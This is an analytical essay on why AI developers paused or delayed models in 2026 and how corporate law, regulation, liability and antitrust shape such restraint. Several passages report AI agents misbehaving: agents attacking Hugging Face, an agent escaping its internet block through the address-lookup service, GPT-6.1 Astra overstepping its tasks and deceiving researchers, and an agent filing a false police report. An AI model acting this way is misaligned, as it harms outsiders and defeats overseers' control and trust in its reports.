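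Anthropic says it had a version of Claude ready in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, but held it back to test it further and avoid speeding up competition. It released Claude in March 2023. No accident had prompted the delay, so on Anthropic's account the company was showing restraint rather than protecting itself. But a young company with few customers may have had other reasons to wait, and nobody knows whether Claude would have attracted as many users as ChatGPT did. The delay also didn't slow competition, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime.

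### The decisions of 2026

| Decision | How long it lasted | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations | From April | Anthropic was selling newer models |
| OpenAI paused some training of models meant for release | Two weeks from late July | Training had resumed |
| OpenAI held back its largest planned training run | Until August 28 | Training had resumed |
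| Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training | Several weeks in the summer | Anthropic had released new models |
| Meta delayed a launch in its Muse family | Unclear | Meta had presented a Muse assistant by mid-September |
| OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models | Up to 11 days, until October 1 | Training had resumed without internet access |
| OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | GPT-6.2 Astra had replaced it on November 17 |
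| Anthropic postponed training its next model | At least six weeks from November 30 | The delay continued |

Claude Mythos Preview is one of the clearer cases of restraint. Anthropic judged the model so good at finding software flaws that it gave up general sales and offered access only to selected organizations, which could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Its revenue still more than doubled in the second quarter, when the limit took effect, because customers kept buying its other models. Anthropic may also have given up less than it seems, since demand already exceeded its computing capacity and selling a large model to everyone would have used more of that capacity.

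Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had put off a Muse launch over safety and security concerns. This delay is harder to assess because its length and cost are unclear. In any case, Meta makes most of its money from advertising.

### Pausing to repair the laboratory

Most of the other pauses followed incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of the systems where developers were training or testing them. On July 20 OpenAI discovered that hundreds of its agents had been attacking Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The same day, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had earlier paused staff access to a different model, designed for long tasks, after failures its tests had not caught.

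OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models for research that let them run code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes this as a way to keep safeguards ahead of the models' abilities.

The pause was at least partly self-protection. OpenAI's systems had attacked another company, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits and tougher regulation. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, and some of its conduct supports that. On August 7 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a coming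 model that had played no part in the attack, could break into well-defended systems unaided. It paused all work on Astra that did not meet new security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it also told the White House it planned to delay the release. But OpenAI had already committed in its published safety policy to pausing at that level of danger, and it would have had trouble defending itself after an accident if it had ignored that commitment.

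OpenAI kept selling its existing products throughout the pause. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, cites outside experts who estimated that investigating the attack used $4 million to $15 million of computing. OpenAI spoke of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure. The new monitoring may cost more than the pause because it adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers. A company that spent $1 billion a quarter running such models would pay another $200 million a quarter for the monitoring.

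OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest training run on August 28, after introducing stricter security. It released Astra in early September but limited who could use the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

The new controls failed within weeks. On September 20 an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found that it could still use the service that looks up web addresses. It used that service to ask a public chatbot for the capital of France, and then asked 18 more questions, most of them about its task. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the training run did not stop automatically, as it should have, and that staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI later decided to stop all other training and testing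 of its most capable models, and announced this on September 25. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the August measures were insufficient.

During this pause OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used program for compressing data. OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's count of 11 days, which evidently starts on the day of the incident. The wider pause began later, so it was shorter.

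OpenAI also abandoned the model that had escaped and lost whatever it had spent training it. Otherwise the commercial effect was small. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, reports that ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running. OpenAI released new models on September 22, two days after the incident. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same day and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on September 28, while OpenAI's training was still on hold.

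Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real companies' systems because test environments were badly configured. It halted outside cybersecurity tests. According to 北京商报, it also paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability. That is nearly 3% of its workforce. Like OpenAI, Anthropic was protecting both itself and other people, since a model that breaks into strangers' computers endangers both. The pauses on this list that followed incidents are therefore weak evidence of whether a company would give up profit to prevent harm that it would never have to pay for.

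### The model OpenAI replaced

GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test because OpenAI planned to sell it within weeks. The company cancelled the October release after internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). The model had gone beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

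Those failings could hurt outsiders, but they also make the model a bad product. A business that asks a model to prepare its accounts does not want it to open other applications and misreport what it did. OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to withhold the model even if it did not care about anyone else's safety.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived on November 17, two days before Anthropic's listing. OpenAI had planned the original release for October, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an update. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, according to figures given to investors and reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. If the withheld model would have brought in a tenth of revenue at that rate, the delay cost OpenAI between $0.2 billion and $0.5 billion in sales. Its adjusted operating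 loss for the quarter was larger, at $10.9 billion, or about $0.8 billion a week.

Even this estimate is probably too high. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only a few weeks, and many people who would have paid for the update presumably kept paying for the older model. A company that withholds an update to a product it already sells gives up much less than one that withholds its only product.

OpenAI did not fall obviously behind while it waited. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. The new model is not safer in every respect. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated it "critical" for cybersecurity risk, and it was the company's first public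 model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and filters in response. Cancelling the earlier release gave OpenAI time for safeguards but did not stop it from selling more capable models.

### How OpenAI's funders reacted

OpenAI was raising money throughout this period, so its funders could have objected by refusing to invest. Reports of its revenue conflict. On October 1, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) put its annual revenue at nearly $70 billion. *OpenAI seek to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion valuation* (The News International) reported that by October 20 OpenAI was telling investors its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. The third-quarter figure reported in November was $10 billion, or $40 billion annualized.

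The two lower figures can both be right. Interfax-Ukraine reports that revenue grew by about 50% from the second quarter to the third. If it grew steadily, revenue would have been about $3.8 billion in September, an annual rate of $46 billion, and the annual rate in October would have been about $52 billion. Steady growth would not give an annual rate of $70 billion in September. That figure may have been the year-end forecast, or may have been based on a different way of counting revenue.

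OpenAI raised less than it had hoped. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that OpenAI had received about $11 billion by November 6 and had lowered its target from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion. By November 12 the total was $15 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine. The $1.25 trillion valuation was below the $1.4 trillion OpenAI first sought, but about 47% above the $852 billion investors agreed to in March.

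Nairametrics attributes the lower target to market conditions and doubts about spending on AI infrastructure, and does not mention the pauses. Some investors may still have disliked the pauses without saying so. OpenAI had also put off its own listing, and Sam Altman gave safety as a reason. The delay meant the company would not have to explain its pauses to public stockholders for another year.

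OpenAI's revenue growth doesn't show that the pauses cost it nothing, let alone that they helped, because the company also released Astra and cut prices on its cheaper models in the same few months. If the pauses reduced third-quarter revenue by $0.3 billion, revenue would have grown by about 55% without them instead of 50%, and nobody outside the company could have detected the loss.

Caution may even attract some investors. According to Hindustan Times, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes told the Associated Press that the laboratories' calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors before their stock market listings. If he is right, a company could use a short, well-publicized pause to build its reputation without sacrificing profit.

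### Who went to court

As of early December 2026, no stockholder is known to have sued over any of these decisions. The reports on OpenAI's funding round don't mention any investor who demanded that the company resume training or made funding conditional on a release date. Private funding agreements are confidential, so such a condition could exist without outsiders knowing.

The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence that the law permits this kind of restraint. OpenAI's directors already have to put safety ahead of investors' interests. Even an investor who had provided all of the $15 billion that OpenAI raised by November 12 would own only about 1.2% of the company, less than the 2% needed to challenge the directors on other matters. After the Hugging Face attack, any company's board could have given a sound business reason for two weeks of repairs.

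CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a lawsuit by four people who pay for AI subscriptions. They claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. Their complaint is about an agreement between competitors, so it does not threaten a company that pauses alone.

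In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofit groups that want more caution accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies of unfair competition under California law. The complaint begins with the Hugging Face attack and lists later incidents, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits don't own shares in the companies and don't need to, because their claim doesn't rest on directors' duties. If they won, judges would push the companies toward restraint.

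### Why a long pause would be different

The companies could afford these pauses because they were short and there was plenty of demand for the products already on sale. Having several models in preparation also helped, since a developer can then hold one back and still release another, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did in September. Anthropic's prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier, Hindustan Times reports.

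The same schedule would make a long pause expensive. If a developer releases a model every two months, a two-week pause extends the gap to two and a half months, which most customers would hardly notice. A one-year pause cancels six releases. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, so a year without releases would leave it with no new models to sell.

Investors would probably also react differently to a pause with no end date. The $15 billion that OpenAI raised by November would cover about four months of adjusted operating losses at the third-quarter rate. It had raised far more in March, but a company losing that much cannot do without investors for long. Investors were willing to fund a company whose next model was a few weeks late, but one that could not say when it would resume would be asking them to cover its losses indefinitely.

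A two-day fall in stock prices hints at how investors might respond to a longer pause. On September 14 and 15, just after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in value. Traders feared developers would buy fewer chips. Prices recovered partly because Amodei and Altman said a slower pace would not mean investing less, according to Hindustan Times. That assurance would be hard to keep during a pause of a year or more, because a company cannot keep buying chips indefinitely for models it isn't allowed to train.

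Companies also knew roughly what they had to do to end the pauses of 2026. OpenAI could test whether it had closed the route its agent had used to reach the internet, and resume work once the route was closed. It is much harder to show that a model won't deceive people in a situation nobody has thought to test. Anthropic plans to begin training its next model in January. If it then finds a problem it doesn't know how to fix, its investors will for the first time face a delay with no known end date.

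## Reforming corporate purpose or regulating every developer

Suppose Anthropic finds a fault in its next model that will take a year to fix. If its directors fear a lawsuit from stockholders, changing their legal duty would help them delay the release. It would help much less if they fear losing customers to OpenAI, because then they need OpenAI to delay too. Reformers have proposed remedies for both problems, along with ways to protect a board from its investors, and governments have already adopted some of these proposals.

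### New duties for directors

If corporate purpose law is what stops AI companies from giving up profit for safety, legislators could require every large AI developer to become a public benefit corporation (PBC). Anthropic and OpenAI already are PBCs, so this would matter most at Alphabet and Meta, whose directors could then openly accept a loss for the sake of safety. The requirement would also stop companies from abandoning the status. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI, which began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, had dropped that status in 2024.

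Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed something similar for all big companies in 2018. Her Accountable Capitalism Act, which never passed, would have made directors of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue consider employees, customers and communities, and would have let employees elect at least 40% of the board. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main AI safety bills now before Congress and describes no provision that would change directors' duties. A draft that senators were negotiating in September comes closer, because it would put a duty of care on AI companies themselves, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

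A PBC's directors must balance several interests, but the law doesn't tell them how much weight to give each one. Suppose a stricter law made directors count every dollar of harm to the public as a fixed number of cents lost by the company. The three-month delay costs $1.7 billion, and it spares the company an expected $1 billion in losses and the public an expected $6 billion in harm. Directors would have to order the delay if the law set the figure at 12 cents or more. If the delay cost $5 billion instead, they would have to order it only at 67 cents or more.

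But these sums depend on the company's own estimate that the delay makes an accident two percentage points less likely. Directors who estimated a reduction of 0.2 points could count public harm in full and still refuse even the cheaper delay, because the total benefit would be only $0.7 billion. A judge would have little basis for saying they were wrong.

Letting more people sue would not solve this. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California are the most developed example of public enforcement in AI, and a legislature could impose the same terms on every developer. But an attorney general would still have to persuade a judge that the directors had misjudged a small risk. A duty that a judge can check, such as not releasing a model until an outside evaluator has reported on it, would be easier to enforce. Such a duty is a safety rule, and there is no reason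 to limit it to companies with a particular legal form.

Companies could also tie directors' and executives' pay to safety. Bebchuk and Tallarita warn that paying executives to look after one group can make them neglect another. An AI company that paid bonuses for preventing theft of its models might focus less on how customers used them. Stockholders, who vote on executives' pay, have little reason to check whether the safety targets are demanding.

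Bebchuk and Tallarita see similar problems in letting other groups elect directors. Nobody knows who would vote on behalf of society's interest in a stable climate, and the same is true of people an AI model might one day harm. If those people did get a seat, the other directors could outvote their representative.

### Protecting the people who can order a delay

A board that investors can replace might need protection from them more than it needs a new duty. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales suggest that founders who want to keep a company's social commitments write them into the charter, issue shares with unequal votes, or set up a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI and Anthropic have each done some of this voluntarily. A legislature or stock exchange could require such protections, for example by making every developer give a safety committee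 its own technical staff, fixed terms and the power to postpone a release.

Bebchuk and Tallarita object that such protection makes directors less accountable to stockholders without making them accountable to anyone else. A protected committee, like a protected founder, might approve every release. Employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits could still press it to do so. The committee's own staff would have less reason to give in if they held no shares, though the engineers who built the model would still hold shares.

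### Whether purpose reform weakens the case for regulation

Bebchuk and Tallarita think purpose reform is worse than useless because it makes regulation less likely. Campaigners can press companies to behave better or press governments to force them to. At the time of the study, five large American environmental organizations together had over 2,000 employees and annual budgets of more than $500 million. If they believed chief executives would cut emissions on their own, they would spend more on persuading executives and less on winning a carbon tax. Some donors and volunteers would move to other causes, and officials who disliked the tax would have a good excuse not to impose it. In a newspaper article, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) suggest that corporate leaders may talk about stakeholders partly to reduce pressure for regulation.

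Experience with AI so far gives this argument only limited support. Campaigners spent much of 2025 contesting OpenAI's restructuring, a dispute over corporate purpose, but California still passed its AI safety law that year. In 2026 the developers' promises of restraint did not satisfy voters. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The developers themselves asked for rules. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI said in June that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide on safeguards. Serious accidents may have sustained demand for regulation that promises would otherwise have weakened.

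One reply to Bebchuk and Tallarita is that companies help write the rules that bind them. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, big technology companies lobby Congress heavily. Leading the Future, a political group that OpenAI's president helped fund, raised more than $100 million for candidates who favored lighter regulation, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that wanted more regulation. A company whose directors had duties to the public might spend less on fighting safety rules. But directors who answer to investors have the same reason to lobby for profit regardless of the company's charter, so the reply works best for companies whose investors can't replace the board.

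Another reply is that regulators know less than developers. Hart and Zingales argue that government can't make companies pay for every harm they cause, and that a harm is often cheaper to avoid than to repair, just as it is more efficient not to burn coal than to clean the air afterward. Similarly, a developer may be the only one who knows that a training method is producing a deceptive model, and it can stop using the method before anyone outside learns of the problem. This is a good reason to want conscientious managers as well as rules. It is also why several of the new proposals would put evaluators inside the companies to see what the staff see.

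### Rules that bind competitors too

Reforming corporate purpose relaxes only the legal limit on giving up profit for safety, while regulation that imposes the same safety duties on all competing developers at once can help whether the main obstacle is law or competition. Under such rules, a company that holds back for safety no longer loses customers to one that doesn't. Stockholders also have weaker grounds to object, because directors breach their duty of loyalty if they break the law for profit, as Laster noted in the Meta case.

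In the example of two developers who each gained $2 billion by releasing first, both would wait if releasing early carried an expected penalty of more than $2 billion. The laws in force at the end of 2026 are mostly less direct. They require developers to plan, test and report, but generally let them choose when to release.

| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
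| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful models | Document models; for the most powerful, test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models, with the main duties on those with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report on new models, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
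| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. The act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Meta refused in 2025 to sign the EU's voluntary code on how to comply, but it must still meet the duties.

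These laws equalize some costs better than others. Every large developer that sells in Europe has to pay for risk assessments, so none can undercut the rest by skipping them. But California's law, SB 53, lets each company write its own safety plan and penalizes it for breaking that plan. A developer that promises to pause at a certain level of danger takes on a legal risk that a rival with a vaguer plan avoids, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. It gave competition as the reason, and nothing shows that the law contributed.

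California's penalty is also tiny for a company of Anthropic's size. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

### What a European fine could deter

Suppose Anthropic released a model a month early by skipping a month of the risk assessment that EU law requires. The company's third-quarter revenue was about $5.6 billion a month. If the new model brought in a tenth of that, as in the earlier example of a delay, the extra month would add about $0.56 billion in sales.

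The maximum fine depends on turnover in the preceding financial year. EU competition cases use the year before the decision, and fines under the AI Act would probably work the same way. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue matched its third, its 2026 total would be about $50.1 billion, and a fine decided in 2027 could reach $1.5 billion, nearly three times what the company gained. But a company that cared only about money would still release early if it thought the chance of paying the maximum was below about 37%.

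Because Anthropic is growing rapidly, the maximum fine depends heavily on which year's revenue is used. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was only $1.2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. If it earned three times as much in the second half, a fine based on that year could not exceed $144 million, or about a quarter of the gain from releasing early. A long investigation would therefore raise the maximum for a growing company. The same percentage also produces a larger fine for a company with other large businesses. On revenue of $400 billion, roughly what Alphabet took in during 2025, the maximum would be $12 billion, even if the model had earned no more than Anthropic's.

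The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. Suppose Europe provides 20% of Anthropic's revenue, and use invented odds for each penalty:

| Consequence of releasing early | Amount | Chance | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month of extra sales | $0.56 billion gained | Certain | $0.56 billion |
| The maximum fine | $1.5 billion lost | 20% | $0.30 billion |
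| Six months without any European sales | $6.8 billion lost | 5% | $0.34 billion |

The two penalties together have an expected cost of $0.64 billion, slightly more than the company gains, though neither alone would outweigh the gain. But the Commission would normally act against one model, not everything the company sells. If Anthropic lost only the new model's European sales for six months, it would lose about $0.7 billion. A 5% chance of that is an expected loss of just $0.03 billion, so the company would still gain by releasing early.

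The real incentive to comply is stronger in some ways. A public finding that the company had skipped safety checks could drive away business customers everywhere, and a Delaware board would breach its duty of loyalty if it decided to break the law just because the company could afford the fine. But the board could judge generously whether the company's testing had met the standard. The incentive to release early may also be stronger, since customers gained in the extra month might stay for years.

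### Making developers pay for accidents

Liability also applies to every developer, and it doesn't require a regulator to know in advance what is safe. In the earlier example, an accident costs the company $50 billion and everyone else $300 billion. If the company had to pay for all of this, cutting the chance of an accident by two percentage points would be worth $7 billion to it, more than the $5 billion cost of the delay. Under shareholder primacy, directors would then have to take the delay seriously for the stockholders' sake.

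This doesn't work when a company can't pay. If it could lose no more than $100 billion, the same reduction in risk would be worth $2 billion to it, so it would accept the $1.7 billion delay and refuse the $5 billion one. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when a smaller accident could have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. The attack on Hugging Face, which did little economic damage, is this kind of near miss. Courts would have to estimate how bad the accident might have been, so the damages would be hard to predict.

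Amodei, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says that AI companies should pay for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with safety rules should not protect them from liability. Under this standard, a company that took reasonable care would pay nothing, even for a serious accident. Amodei also thinks liability is not enough without regulation.

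### The accord and the bills

The White House chose a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since told developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Because all the main American developers signed, the accord could equalize their auditing costs. But no court can enforce it, so a company that expects its rivals to do the minimum has little reason to do more.

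The government has also used its power more directly, forcing Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA. An order to a single company makes that company safer but sends its customers to competitors, the problem that common rules are supposed to avoid.

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December, but several proposals would go much further than the accord.

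| Proposal | Who would check models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Set binding standards, block releases and limit the pace of development |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal standards |
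| Anthropic's draft | Registered outside evaluators, whom developers could pay | Ask a federal judge to halt a model in extreme cases |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills in Congress. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing center limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. One of its sponsors, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as a minimum that states could exceed.

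Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. A developer that released a model every two months would release nine during those 18 months.

The bills also need a president who will sign them, and Trump has dismissed calls for a slower pace. Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override his veto. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster.

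### Amodei's plan and the antitrust problem

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants capabilities to improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up, but he does not ask companies to stop training models. He proposes three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic has promised to do this regardless of what its rivals decide. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turns this proposal into five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

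An agreement between AI companies to pause may be illegal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American antitrust law judges most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms. But courts automatically condemn a few kinds, however good the reasons for them, including agreements to limit output. An agreement not to release models until January closely resembles one of these, because the companies are agreeing not to sell a product.

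Safety may not be a defense even if a court weighs benefits and harms. An association of engineers whose ethical code banned competitive bidding once argued before the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this argument because the law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and an industry may not decide otherwise for itself.

*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme that starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and tells the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead thinks the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each decides alone whether to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct agreement,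 though one company's failed test would still delay another's product. Firm promises, inspections and penalties would make the pause more reliable but would also be the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

The two-developer example shows why courts are suspicious. Each company earned $3 billion when both rushed and $5 billion when both waited, and antitrust law exists to prevent agreements that raise every competitor's profits. The whole gain in the example came from avoiding accidents, but in a real agreement some of it might come from keeping prices high or spending less on training, and a judge would have trouble telling how much came from safety.

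Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Antitrust officials were skeptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, The Indian Express). OpenAI's top lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety.

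Some of this disagreement comes from people talking about different kinds of cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the government told companies in 2014 that they could share technical information about cyberattacks. Developers can probably warn each other about a dangerous flaw on the same basis. The 2014 statement does not settle whether they can agree on when to release models or how fast to improve them, which a slowdown would require. Companies that make such agreements without permission risk paying triple any damages that customers prove. Four AI subscribers have already sued over an alleged agreement to slow down.

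Felstead prefers a statute that requires every developer to stop when a model reaches a defined level of danger. Such a law would remove most of the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. It would also bind developers that would never have signed an agreement. In June he thought such a law was unlikely to pass soon, but the SAFE AI Act's limits on the pace of development would have much the same effect.

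### Rules that suit the companies proposing them

A slower race may benefit whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Karpf also doubts that the industry should police itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a small group of companies should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver.

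Compliance costs can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. A rule that costs $20 million a year to meet would take 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, but 20% of the revenue of a startup that takes in $100 million. Most of the proposals address this by exempting smaller developers. In a post archived by The Code, someone evidently speaking for Anthropic says the company tries to support rules that slow the leading developers and help their challengers, and gives SB 53's exemption as an example. According to Frazier (2026) in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, startups dispute that a $500 million threshold spares them the cost. Exempt startups might still bear it if, for instance, large customers asked every supplier to meet the same standard.

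Exempting small developers weakens the argument that safety rules keep out newcomers, but it also makes the rules less effective against a race. A small developer that copies a leader's methods could release a dangerous model without meeting the same duties. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover that developer, but would also burden some companies that can hardly afford to comply.

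Anthropic's draft bill shows how a company can support regulation and still limit it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it seemed likely to do over $1 billion of damage soon, or to leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to act, and the bill would prevent other agencies from suspending a model, as the government had done to Anthropic in June. It would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by CNA, found the draft reasonable and more than other developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. By late November, Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further in most areas.

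The choice of auditor raises a similar concern. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. An auditor that earns $200 million a year from one client has a strong reason to keep that client happy, even if the payment doesn't depend on its findings. The article also objects to METR, the nonprofit evaluator that Amodei named as an example. METR takes no money from AI companies, but a co-founder of one of its funders now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. The government evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act would avoid both problems if Congress funded them well enough to compete with developers for staff.

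A rule isn't necessarily bad because incumbents might profit from it. A limit on the pace of development could both prevent accidents and preserve Anthropic's lead. The best check is whether Anthropic supports rules that would burden it more than its rivals, and its record on this is mixed so far.

### Developers in other countries

American rules would not bind a company that trains its models in China and sells them elsewhere. Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run *Global Times* made the opposite complaint, that Amodei's plan was meant to hold China back and keep it out of AI governance. It had some reason to think so, since Amodei wants restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against copying American models, according to The Indian Express'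 *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

How much this objection matters depends on how far ahead the regulated companies are. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed models by about four months. If a law made American developers take seven months to do work that now takes six, competitors who kept their present speed would gain a month every seven months and catch up after about two years and four months. If a law stopped American development completely, they would catch up in four months.

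The American lead would last longer if foreign developers depended on American progress. A foreign company that trains its model partly on the answers of an American model has less to copy when the American developer slows down. The lead would disappear sooner if the law drove researchers abroad.

Governments can extend their rules beyond their borders to some extent by controlling access to their markets. A Chinese developer that wants European customers must follow the EU's rules, just as an American one must. This works less well for models that anyone can download, because a company in Europe can run a copy whether or not the model's developer has complied.

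An international limit would avoid the problem if countries could check that others were keeping to it. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the letter more than 1,100 AI workers signed in July asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for these checks. The United States and China have since taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The two governments could use it to tell each other about accidents, but not to check how large a model the other is training.
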